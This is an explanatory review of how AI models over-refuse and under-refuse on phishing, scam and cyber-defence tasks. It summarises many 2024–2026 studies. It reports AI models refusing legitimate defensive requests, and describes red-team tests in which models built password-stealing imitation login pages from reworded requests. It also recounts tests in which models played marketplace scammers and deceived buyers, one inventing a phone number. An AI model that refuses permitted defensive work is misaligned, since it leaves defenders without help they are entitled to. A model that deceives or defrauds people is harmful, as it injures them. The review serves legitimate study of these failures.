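One experiment suggests that adding an image may make some newer models more likely to refuse a borderline request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same harmless requests with and without a blank white image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of plainly neutral requests either way. On 100 borderline requests, all involving deception or harassment, its refusals rose from 12% to 63% with the image. GPT-4o mini's rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not increase. Telling the models to ignore the image undid only a small part of the effect.

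The blank image had some benefit, as it also reduced the success of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. But it carried no information about any request, so a model that refuses more often because of it is reacting to the form of the request. Refusals rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran on their own machines with no filter. Three other open-weight models showed no increase.

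Llama's behaviour would fit this pattern if a strange address made an otherwise neutral question borderline, and the screenshot then triggered a refusal. This is a guess, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not test Llama. It would be easy to check by pairing each screenshot first with the brand's real address and then with the phisher's. If Llama refused both equally often, the suspicious look of the address could not be the reason.

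### Other pictures, other models

General tests of picture refusals are a poor guide to how a model will treat phishing pages. *MOSSBench*, from June 2024, contains 300 harmless questions about pictures that might trigger a refusal. On the models' websites, GPT-4o refused 2% of them and Claude 3 Opus refused 76%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 31% through its API, and Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that extra filters on the website may explain the difference.

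One third of the questions concern pictures that show something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. Claude 3 Opus, used through its website, refused 95 of these 100 questions. A screenshot in a fraud warning is the same kind of picture. To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers added a correct description of the picture and the user's harmless intention to 30 refused questions. The models still refused most of the questions about pictures opposing harm, so misreading the picture was not the main problem.

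Which model refuses more often depends on the kind of image. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked models to describe images of written instructions, half of which were harmful, such as instructions for making a bomb. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B only 7.0%, the reverse of their order in Ji and Kim's study. Both answered at least 99% of the harmless ones. A likely reason for the reversal is that the harmful images describe a crime in words, whereas a good phishing page looks like any other login page. Some of these refusals were not clearly mistaken, because a full description would repeat the dangerous text. Ren and colleagues wanted models to describe the image and warn about its contents without repeating the details.

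Refusal rates on this test vary widely among newer models. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the harmful images and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 13.9%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout refused 70.3%, ten times as many as the older Llama 3.2 11B, and it also refused 12.7% of the harmless images. Researchers would have to rerun Ji and Kim's test to find out whether Llama 4 would name the brand on a phishing page.

A model's system prompt also affects how often it refuses. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a rerun of *MOSSBench*, one safety-minded system prompt led Qwen3-VL to refuse 40.3% of the harmless questions. A similar prompt in a company's phishing detector might cause many refusals that the model would not produce without it.

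No published study seems to have counted how often the vision models of 2026 refuse phishing pages. Some indirect evidence comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused 35% of the *MOSSBench* questions but caught 87% of 289 phishing brands from their screenshots and page text in Bhargude and colleagues' test. It therefore refused at most 13% of them, unless the researchers excluded refusals from the count.

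Claude 3 Sonnet refused 65% of the *MOSSBench* questions, more than any other model that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested through an API. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, nevertheless use it to read screenshots in a phishing detector that checks about 60,000 suspicious addresses a week. The detector caught 91.4% of the phishing pages in a set of 2,765 addresses from social media and forums. Chen and colleagues' prompt may reduce refusals, because they tell Claude that it is an image analysis specialist and ask it to describe what it sees, then to suggest whether anything looks suspicious "without making a definitive verdict".

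Claude's refusal rate can't be inferred from the 91.4%, because the detector has four other tools, including one that reads the page's text and one that searches the web. When Chen and colleagues removed the screenshot tool, the detector still caught 88.6% of the phishing pages, but its overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 77.0% because it raised many more false alarms. Claude must have been describing a good share of the screenshots for the tool's removal to make that much difference.

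## Scam messages, fraud education and phishing exercises

People usually reach a phishing page through a link in a message, and they often ask about the message first. Suppose a text says the recipient owes $6.99 for a road toll and must pay through a link today to avoid a fine. A retired man who receives it might ask a chat model whether it is a scam. His daughter might ask how the trick works so she can explain it to him. A volunteer who teaches internet safety at the library might ask for a realistic example to show her students.

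A fraudster would get little from the first answer, although he could test his own drafts on a model until one passed. From the second, he would learn that a small sum discourages checking and a deadline rushes people, which he already knows if he wrote the text. But the third answer is the scam message itself, and he would only have to add his link. The model might give him and the volunteer the same answer, so nobody could tell from it who had asked. For a class, the model could add notes on the warning signs or leave the link blank, but a fraudster could undo both in seconds.

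More realistic phishing examples are more useful to both trainers and attackers. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails generated by language models, participants often distrusted a professional-looking email because they expected that kind of request to come by another route, such as a phone call or Teams. An email that fitted the habits of a particular workplace would be more convincing. The study suggests that models could produce tailored training examples efficiently if people reviewed them for unsafe or invasive content, but it did not test whether such training works.

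### Judging messages

*How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?* (Bartell, 2026), a study published by the security training organisation SANS, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini on the same 2,000 legitimate and suspicious emails in six runs. ChatGPT accepted all 2,000, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot processed fewer but was accurate and reliable on those. Gemini returned inconsistent, partial or malformed output.

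Bartell's abstract gives no count for Copilot or Gemini, and it does not describe the missing emails as refusals. A chat product can also drop an email because the batch is too long or the reply gets cut off, for example halfway through a table, and these are reliability faults. The study is therefore evidence that ChatGPT rarely if ever refuses this task, but it can't be used to calculate a false refusal rate for Copilot or Gemini.

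In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), Lu, Butler and their colleagues collected 175,430 scam messages and conversations that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four models whether each one looked like a scam, in plain words that a worried recipient might use. GPT-5, which they reached through Microsoft's Azure service, refused 6,149 of them, or 3.5%, because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity.

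Swearing has no bearing on whether a message is a scam. Every message in the set was one, so each refusal withheld a warning. Lu and Butler report no such pattern for the three models they ran on their own machines, which suggests that an Azure filter, rather than GPT-5's safety training, caused the refusals. They point out that a scammer could add foul language to stop the model from giving a verdict. This would work better for some scams than others, since swearing would make a message supposedly from a bank less believable. Some of the profanity may have come from the recipients, because the researchers took some of their data from forums where people taunt scammers for fun.

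GPT-5 labelled 18.8% of the scams harmless, or roughly 33,000 messages, over five times as many as it refused. The older Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations. Those conversations were general chat, though, and a genuine text from a bank would be harder to recognise as harmless. The models struggled most with scams that open with a friendly message supposedly sent to a wrong number. They had to answer "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM", so they could not express doubt.

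Models may do better on phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a large set, with no false alarms. It therefore refused at most 2.75% of them, unless the researchers excluded refusals. The models in the study did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its sender intended, and asking about suspicion caused no extra false alarms.

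### Explaining scams and writing mock ones

No published study appears to have measured how often models refuse to teach about scams or to write mock phishing emails for staff training. An opinion article, CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026), reports that security staff who build phishing simulations meet refusals, but it gives no figures. The existing measurements come from researchers who were looking for the opposite problem, models that help criminals.

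The same reply to a phishing request can count as a success in one test and a failure in another. In *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini, each through its website and its API, along with Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In August 2024 they sent each of these six systems 13 requests for phishing emails or pages, ten times each. All six produced phishing material in response to at least some of the direct requests. One kind of direct request said the material was for training or research, and the researchers counted compliance with it as a safety failure. A test of over-blocking could use the same wording and count refusal as the failure.

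Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They sent 14 models a series of requests about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and collected 20,088 graded results. Some requests were openly criminal, while others gave an innocent reason for wanting the same information, such as preparing a security presentation. A grading model scored each reply on two six-point scales. The first measured whether the reply contained usable attack materials, which roughly corresponds to writing an example, and the second measured how much information it gave beyond a web search, which is closer to explaining.

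On the materials scale, 88.5% of replies were refusals or generic information, and the rest contained at least a customised draft. On the information scale, 67.5% were refusals or offered no more than a basic search would. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the models seem to have explained frauds more readily than they produced materials for them. They also gave more help when the purpose sounded innocent.

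The 88.5% figure combines refusals with generic answers. It doesn't measure false refusals, because Mai and colleagues designed every request to represent a criminal's. However, a teacher preparing a class on romance scams might send something very like their innocent versions. She would then probably get similar replies, and the vague ones would help her less than her purpose deserved.

### When models help with fraud

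Models are more likely to refuse when the user admits to planning a fraud. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, reporters asked six chatbots for emails to deceive older people. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the request made the intent plain. Grok wrote such an email, with a warning not to use it in the real world.

Two later studies tested requests that did not state a criminal purpose. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to build imitations of login pages for Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. The models answered 96.8% of 30,192 requests, and 28,121 of the answers displayed properly as web pages. When the researchers typed invented passwords into these pages, the accompanying code captured and stored them on 10,889 pages, or 38.7% of those that displayed properly and 36% of all requests.

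The 96.8% figure describes results for a persistent user who hides his purpose, so it does not show that models nearly always agree to openly stated phishing requests. The researchers reworded many requests to avoid refusals and regenerated outputs that failed. They used the word "phishing" only in some requests to models with their safeguards removed. Volunteers who compared the pages with the real ones rated their similarity at only 2.02 out of 5 on average.

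GPT-5 refused more often than any other model tested, from 12% of the Facebook requests to 24% of the Wells Fargo requests. Even when it answered, only about a third of its pages stored a password, compared with 90% of GPT-4.1's. Most of GPT-5's pages were generic login forms that didn't name the company, and some sent the visitor to the real site without storing anything. Ji and colleagues think these redirections may have suppressed the harmful part, though they don't claim to know the cause. The four models without safeguards answered almost everything but built working pages less often than GPT-4.1, so lack of coding skill limited them more than refusal did.

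Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would conduct a scam themselves. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play a seller on Facebook Marketplace who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each version. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

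Squire distinguishes refusals from warnings. The model stops selling in both, but it refuses by telling the operator, who wrote the seller's instructions, that it won't take part, and it warns by telling the buyer that this may be a scam. The model can also concede by staying in the role but agreeing that the buyer pays nothing until the furniture arrives. The table gives the outcomes of each model's 120 conversations.

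| Model | Refused the operator | Warned the buyer | Conceded payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 104 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
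| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 0 | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing the operator stops that model from taking the money, but the operator can switch to another model and approach the same buyer again. The buyer learns nothing from the refusal unless the operator's software passes it on. A warning gives her information she can use against the next seller too, but it doesn't always work. Muse Spark went back to selling after four other warnings, and the buyer paid in three of those conversations. Some buyers were models themselves and dismissed a warning as prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's behaviour. A human buyer probably wouldn't make that mistake.

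The buyer paid in 25 of Opus's conversations, compared with 78 of Sonnet's and 90 of GPT-6.1's. Refusal counts don't show this difference, because Opus refused only 3 times and the other two never refused. Opus may have done better partly because it suspected a test, as its reasoning showed in 38 conversations.

Recognising the scam did not always stop a model. In 472 conversations, the reasoning or messages that Squire could read showed that the seller had recognised a possible scam, and the buyer still paid in 133 of these. In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no way to deliver any. Kimi invented a phone number for 16 guarded buyers who wanted proof of identity, and all 16 paid. Anyone teaching a class on marketplace scams could use that result to show why a name and phone number in a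 chat don't prove who the seller is.

The payment rates don't carry over to people, because Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them what would persuade them to pay. The seller's instructions contained no statement that the arrangement was a scam or that the furniture didn't exist. An honest seller could have written similar instructions, though he would have had less reason to discourage the buyer from collecting the furniture, as these did. If an honest seller had written them, Grok's 120 refusals would have been false refusals.

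### Both errors in one model

Llama 3.2 refused about 18% of requests to name the brand on a phishing page when given the screenshot and address, according to an estimate from Ji and Kim's figures. In PhishGen, it refused only 11% of requests to build an imitation login page, so it apparently refused the harmless task more often than the harmful one. The comparison is rough, because the PhishGen researchers had worked to avoid refusals and may have used a different size of the model, but it shows over-blocking and under-blocking in the same model family. GPT-5 shows a similar pattern when its provider's filter is included. Through Azure, it refused to judge thousands of real scam messages, while in PhishGen it answered 81% of the requests for imitation pages, although most of those pages didn't work.

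A system can refuse harmless requests and still comply with harmful ones, because it may refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. For example, a filter that reacts to swearing will block someone who pastes in an abusive scam message but allow a polite request from a fraudster. Making such a system stricter or looser reduces one error but increases the other, so a developer who wants fewer of both has to change the criteria it uses to refuse requests.

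## What triggers refusals in real defensive requests

In a study published in March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B replied to the 2,390 requests from student defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. They called the pattern they found "defensive refusal bias", meaning that safety-trained models refuse authorised defensive work when the request is worded like an attack. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

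### Refusals by model, task and wording

Each conversation was one request and one reply. The researchers classed 291 replies (12.2%) as refusals. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The average of these three rates is 12.1%, close to the overall rate, so each model probably accounts for about a third of the conversations. It isn't clear whether all three received the same requests. If they didn't, differences between the requests could explain part of the gap between Claude and Llama.

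The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis. These categories are rough because Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by searching for words such as "ransomware", "exploit" or "harden", and put each request in the first of eight categories it matched. Log analysis came last, so a question about logs that mentioned malware, a breach or a password went into another category, and the log questions that remained contained few alarming words. The researchers also don't say how many requests each category contained, so the 43.8% could be just 7 refusals out of 16.

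They then compared requests by wording. They searched for eleven words that often describe attacks, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". They also searched for authorisation signals, which are words or phrases the user includes to claim permission or a defensive role, such as "blue team" or "authorized".

| Requests | Refusal rate | Refusals out of requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 291 of 2,390 |
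| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| With an authorisation signal | 21.8% | about 29 of 135 |
| Without an authorisation signal | 11.6% | about 262 of 2,255 |
| With both | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| With attack vocabulary only | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |

Campbell and colleagues give the percentages but only the first pair of counts. The others can be worked out. If n requests contained attack vocabulary, then

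0.305n + 0.112(2,390 − n) = 291

which gives n ≈ 121. The published percentages are rounded, so n could be slightly different, and 118 is the whole number that best fits all of them. The same method gives roughly 135 requests with an authorisation signal, and 10 with both.

The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both attack vocabulary and an authorisation signal, but this was only 5 refusals out of 10 requests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. That range includes the 28.7% rate for requests with attack vocabulary alone, so the study doesn't show that adding an authorisation signal to these requests makes refusal more likely.

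The evidence for an effect of attack vocabulary alone is stronger, because chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 30.5% and 11.2%. However, the researchers compared requests that happened to contain attack terms with different requests that didn't. The study's abstract wrongly describes these requests as "semantically equivalent". Requests that contain words like "payload" may also be riskier, which could explain some of the gap. An appendix introduces an experiment that removes attack terms from refused requests, but the instructions printed there are to remove authorisation signals and keep the attack terms.

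### What counted as a refusal

The researchers found refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, such as "I'm unable to". To check this method, three of them read 200 replies. The search had flagged 50% of these as refusals, while the readers, by majority vote, counted 35%. The search results matched the readers' verdicts on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals, and that the search missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

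Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. That would follow if the 200 replies were an ordinary random sample, as they say, but such a sample would have contained about 12% flagged replies, not 50%. They probably drew half of it from the flagged replies and half from the rest. In that case the errors roughly cancel:

refusals among flagged replies: 291 × 0.65 ≈ 189
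refusals among the other replies: 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 105
estimated refusal rate: 294 / 2,390 ≈ 12.3%

This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five missed refusals, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. The overall rate may still be about right, even though a third of the replies counted toward it were not refusals.

The comparisons between kinds of request are more doubtful. Two of the search patterns were "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful reply to a malware question could well say that a file is potentially malicious, and the search would count that reply as a refusal. Replies about firewalls or user accounts are less likely to contain such phrases. False alarms may therefore have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis and for requests with attack vocabulary more than the others. Reading the 118 replies to requests with attack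 vocabulary would show how many were wrongly counted as refusals.

The researchers also describe the 12.2% in two ways. In the paper, the figure covers outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on the company's website, Campbell (2026) calls it the rate of "outright refusal" and adds that it would be higher with vague answers included. The published search patterns don't test for vagueness, so they would have missed a vague answer unless it also included an apology or a warning.

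### A word list or a resemblance

A model could refuse a request because of particular words in it, or because the request as a whole resembles those the model learned to refuse in training. Campbell and colleagues tested these explanations by trying to predict which requests the models had refused.

The researchers turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained a classifier to predict refusals from the embeddings and tested it on requests left out of its training. They measured its success with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

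The embeddings predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827. The list of attack words and authorisation signals had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing, and the task category had 0.569. If the models had been refusing on the basis of a list like this, the list would have predicted refusals far better. It predicted them poorly because 255 of the 291 refusals in the table (88%) were of requests that contained none of the eleven attack words.

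Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. The models refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to each refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to each answered request. Both results suggest that the models had learned to refuse requests that broadly resemble harmful ones (see the section on safety training).

The attack words may still affect refusals despite the word list's low AUC. They appeared in about 12% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones, and a feature that rare can't raise the AUC above about 0.54 on its own, even if it nearly triples the chance of refusal. The test also rules out only this list. Embeddings reflect the words in a text as well as its overall meaning, and a longer list including "malware" and "password" might have predicted refusals much better.

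Errors in the refusal search may also have made the embeddings seem better at predicting refusals. If the search wrongly flagged many good answers about malware as refusals, a classifier could predict those flags by recognising the topic. About two thirds of the requests closest to a refused one got an answer, so resemblance only partly explains refusals.

### Whether every request was harmless

Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake because everyone in the competition had permission to be there, but one of their own examples shows the difficulty with this. Llama refused to write a "sprayer", a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The user wanted it to train participants in a competition try-out.

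The purpose was legitimate, but the program acts as the attacker in the exercise, and the request didn't limit it to machines the user was allowed to test. Based on its text alone, the request is dual-use. Whether a refusal would count as a false refusal depends on how the policy classifies the request, as with the student's password-guessing program discussed earlier.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the request without its authorisation signals. In the new version, the event was a "cybersecurity challenge" and the purpose was to improve the users' skills. Llama responded with an outline of the program. Both versions asked for the same tool, so Llama should have either answered both or refused both.

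Most of the 2,390 requests were probably more clearly defensive than this one. But the study's 12.2% is a false refusal rate only if every request was harmless under the policy that applied, and nobody has published a check of the individual requests.

### Why stating authority might backfire

In this study, the models refused 21.8% of requests from users who said they were on the blue team, compared with 11.6% of other requests, although one would expect that information to make a model more helpful. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may treat a justification as further evidence that the request is sensitive. Or it may have learned to associate claims of authority with attacks, because attackers often make false ones to get round refusals.

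A simpler explanation is that people may mention their authority mainly when they ask for something risky. Someone asking how to read a log file has little reason to say they are on the blue team. The models might therefore have refused these requests because of what they asked for, with or without the claim of authority.

The rewriting experiment removed the authorisation signals but kept the tasks. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about eleven fewer refusals. Taken at face value, this means the signals caused about 8 points of the 10-point gap and riskier tasks caused the other 2.

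However, the researchers describe rewriting the refused requests. If they resent only those, the refusal rate could only fall, because models' replies vary and some requests would have been answered on a second try anyway. A later test gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent newer models the same security requests several times and found that repeat runs disagreed about 7% of the time on whether the model fully complied. If half of those changes went from refusal to help, chance alone would account for 3 or 4 of the 8 points. Riskier tasks could then explain as much as 6 points of the original gap. Resending the refused requests unchanged would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

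The rewriting could also change more than the signal. In the sprayer example, the new version dropped the plan to train other people. The list of signals, which included "our network" and "defender", was also loose. A search for "defender" would also find questions about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. The researchers kept "PowerShell" from counting as "shell" but describe no similar step for "defender", so a student asking how to configure an antivirus program may have counted as someone claiming authority.

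A better test would compare identical requests with and without a claim of authority. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, did this with legal roles. They sent four small open-weight models 1,000 requests from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are harmless, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". The opening significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. Qwen3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without the opening, and its refusals changed little with it.

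The requests were identical, so riskier tasks can't explain the increase. The researchers also ran the models on their own computer with randomness turned off, which rules out a provider's filter and chance variation between runs. The increase depended heavily on the language. When the user claimed to work for a national supreme court, Apertus's refusals rose from 1.6% to 25% in French but only from 2% to 3.8% in German, averaged over the five subjects tested. If refusals depended on whether the user really had authority, translations of the same claim should have had similar effects.

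Kucherenko and colleagues also tried an opening that told the models to ignore their usual restrictions. Gemma and Apertus refused less often after this opening than after the claims of legal authority. This result can't distinguish between the two explanations that the Scale AI team proposed. If models mistake claims of authority for attempts to get round refusals, an open attempt should provoke at least as many refusals, but it can also succeed, which would lower the count.

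The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the supreme-court opening raised Llama's refusals from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs in any language, with or without that opening. These results cover only criminal law and models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they show that a stated role can cause refusals, but not how often it does so for security analysts.

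### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have rerun the competition requests on newer models. Several 2026 studies have tested parts of the finding in other ways, and their results vary by model.

In the closest match for an open-weight model, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Refusal*) asked Gemma 4 31B to repair 59 known security flaws in Java programs, changing only the wording of the request. With ordinary code-review wording, the model produced a usable patch for 32 of the flaws. That number fell to 13 when the request said this was an authorised internal security review, and to 8 when it used professional security terms instead. Three of the patches produced with the code-review wording stopped the flaw from being triggered, but none of those produced with either security wording did.

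Here a reply counted as "usable" if the researchers could extract a patch from it, so the unusable replies include badly formatted answers as well as refusals. The wording seems to have mattered mainly for repairs. When the researchers asked the same model to detect, classify or locate flaws, at least 97% of its answers were usable across the three wordings combined.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found a similar effect in a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. When asked to make sense of scrambled but harmless JavaScript, the model refused all five requests that presented the job as security work and none of the five plain requests. The experiment used one piece of code and identified refusals by keyword search, so it shows only that the effect can occur.

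Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested how more recent hosted models respond to stated roles in November 2026. For each of 50 vulnerable programs, they asked for an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. They counted explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept that would still leave an attacker much to do. Their percentages imply 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones. They sent each request on its own and with each of four introductions, which described the user as a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, an authorised penetration tester or someone running a benchmark.

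Claude Opus 5.5 answered 39 of the 73 safe requests when they had no introduction, 27 when the user claimed to be a student, and at most 37 with any other introduction. It refused every risky request in all cases, so the introductions made it less helpful but no safer. The student introduction had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, cutting its refusals of risky requests from 42 of 77 to 16 without changing its answers to safe ones. The introductions hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

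The researchers ran each request only once, so the smaller changes, such as Opus 5.5's drop from 39 to 37, could be due to chance. The larger changes suggest that a stated role still affects some current systems, but it doesn't consistently raise refusals.

In Saebo and colleagues' main test, 99.5% of the refusals by closed models came from the providers' filters, including switches to a weaker model. Only five of Opus 5.5's refusals came from the model itself, so its reaction to the student introduction probably came from a filter. Gemma and Apertus also reacted to the introduction, with no provider's filter in place, so similar wording effects can evidently arise in either a filter or the model itself.

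Agents may also refuse because of what they see in the system they are asked to work on. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, built simple practice servers with deliberate flaws and made them appear at the web addresses of real organisations in fields such as government and healthcare. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request to test these servers, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said they refused partly because the address belonged to a real production website. An agent that believes the address is a hospital's is right to be careful about attacking it, but it could have inspected the server before deciding.

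The same researchers describe a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a test of the site's login system. Claude Code refused, explaining that it couldn't verify the claim. This suggests that stating authority could also backfire by raising the question of permission, which the user can't settle just by claiming to have it. One example can't show how often this happens, and whether a provider should accept such claims is a separate question.

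Newer models seem to have little trouble with requests that have an obviously legitimate purpose. Yang and colleagues took real questions from Security StackExchange and had three experts sort them into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fully answered 199 of 200 benign requests in one set of tests. This is far better than the 2024 models did in the Scale AI study, but the newer models were tested on clearer cases. The experts kept only questions whose classification they all agreed on, while the competition requests included borderline cases such as the password sprayer. On the 50 ambiguous questions, the eight models fully complied 75.3% of the time.

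Yang and colleagues also found that earlier refusals in a conversation reduce full compliance, an effect the Scale AI study could not have detected because each of its conversations had only one request. When they placed each ambiguous question after an invented exchange in which the model had already refused it twice, full compliance fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. A defender who repeats a refused question in the same conversation may therefore be less likely to get a full answer than someone asking it for the first time.

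## Why safety training produces refusals that are too broad

A model often can't tell from a request alone whether the user wants to stop an attack or carry one out. Its training determines how much doubt is enough to make it refuse.

### The price of each mistake

Suppose that training penalises a harmful answer by H points and a needless refusal by N points, and that a fraction p of the requests worded in a certain way are harmful. Refusing all of them brings a smaller penalty than answering all of them when

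pH > (1 − p)N, or p > N / (H + N)

If training penalizes refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one equally, the model does best to refuse only when a request is more likely harmful than not. If the penalty for answering a harmful request is 20 times as large, the model does best to refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1/21, just under 5%. That includes a kind of request that is harmless 19 times out of 20.

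AI companies rarely publish the penalties they use, so outsiders can't work out this threshold for a commercial model. But the companies have reasons to penalize harmful answers heavily. A harmful answer can lead to a crime, a lawsuit or a news story, while a user who is refused may just close the window.

OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour had models refuse outright any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that resembled such a request too closely. OpenAI considers this policy appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023, which did not reason before answering. Many refusals of harmless requests from that period therefore followed the policy and were not training errors.

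An experiment with small models shows how much the balance of penalties matters. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. A weight, α, set how much each group counted:

training loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary answers)

The training loss measures how far the model's answers are from those in the training set. After training, the researchers tested the models on harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests. An unofficial version of Llama 3 that seldom refuses anything had refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training. After training only on refusals (α = 1), it refused all of them. When each ordinary example had four times the weight of each refusal (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. Developers can therefore reduce needless refusals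 by penalizing them more heavily, but much depends on which examples they use for training.

### What the examples teach

One harmful request in Xue and colleagues' study is for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The harmless rewrite is for a way to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. The two requests share most of their content. When a developer trains a model to refuse the first, the model also learns to associate the cabinet, the office and the documents with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these harmless elements "refusal triggers". A request for a fake bank email would have its own triggers, such as the bank, the customer and the account, which also appear in questions from people checking whether an email is genuine.

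The researchers then reworded the harmless requests step by step to make them less like the originals. With α = 0.2, the Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 71% to 45%. The rate for a Llama 2 chat model trained by a slightly different method fell from 67% to 32%. In the Llama 2 model's activations, the ordinary questions it refused from another test were also closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits the evidence from the student cyber-defence contest, where a request's overall resemblance to refused requests predicted refusals better than a list of attack words did.

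This experiment produced more extreme over-refusal than any commercial model shows. In one run, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, even though the researchers had added about 22,000 general-purpose examples to the refusals it was trained on.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) reported that models trained on safety examples could refuse harmless requests, often with a generic reply. XSTest, released the same year, measures this with 250 harmless prompts.

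In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data to test which part of a refusal makes models refuse too broadly. A typical refusal in that data has a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim took 256 of these examples and made versions with only one of the two parts. They also varied whether the explanation was specific ("counterfeiting money is illegal") or generic ("this kind of behavior is illegal"). They then took models with no earlier safety training and fine-tuned them on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

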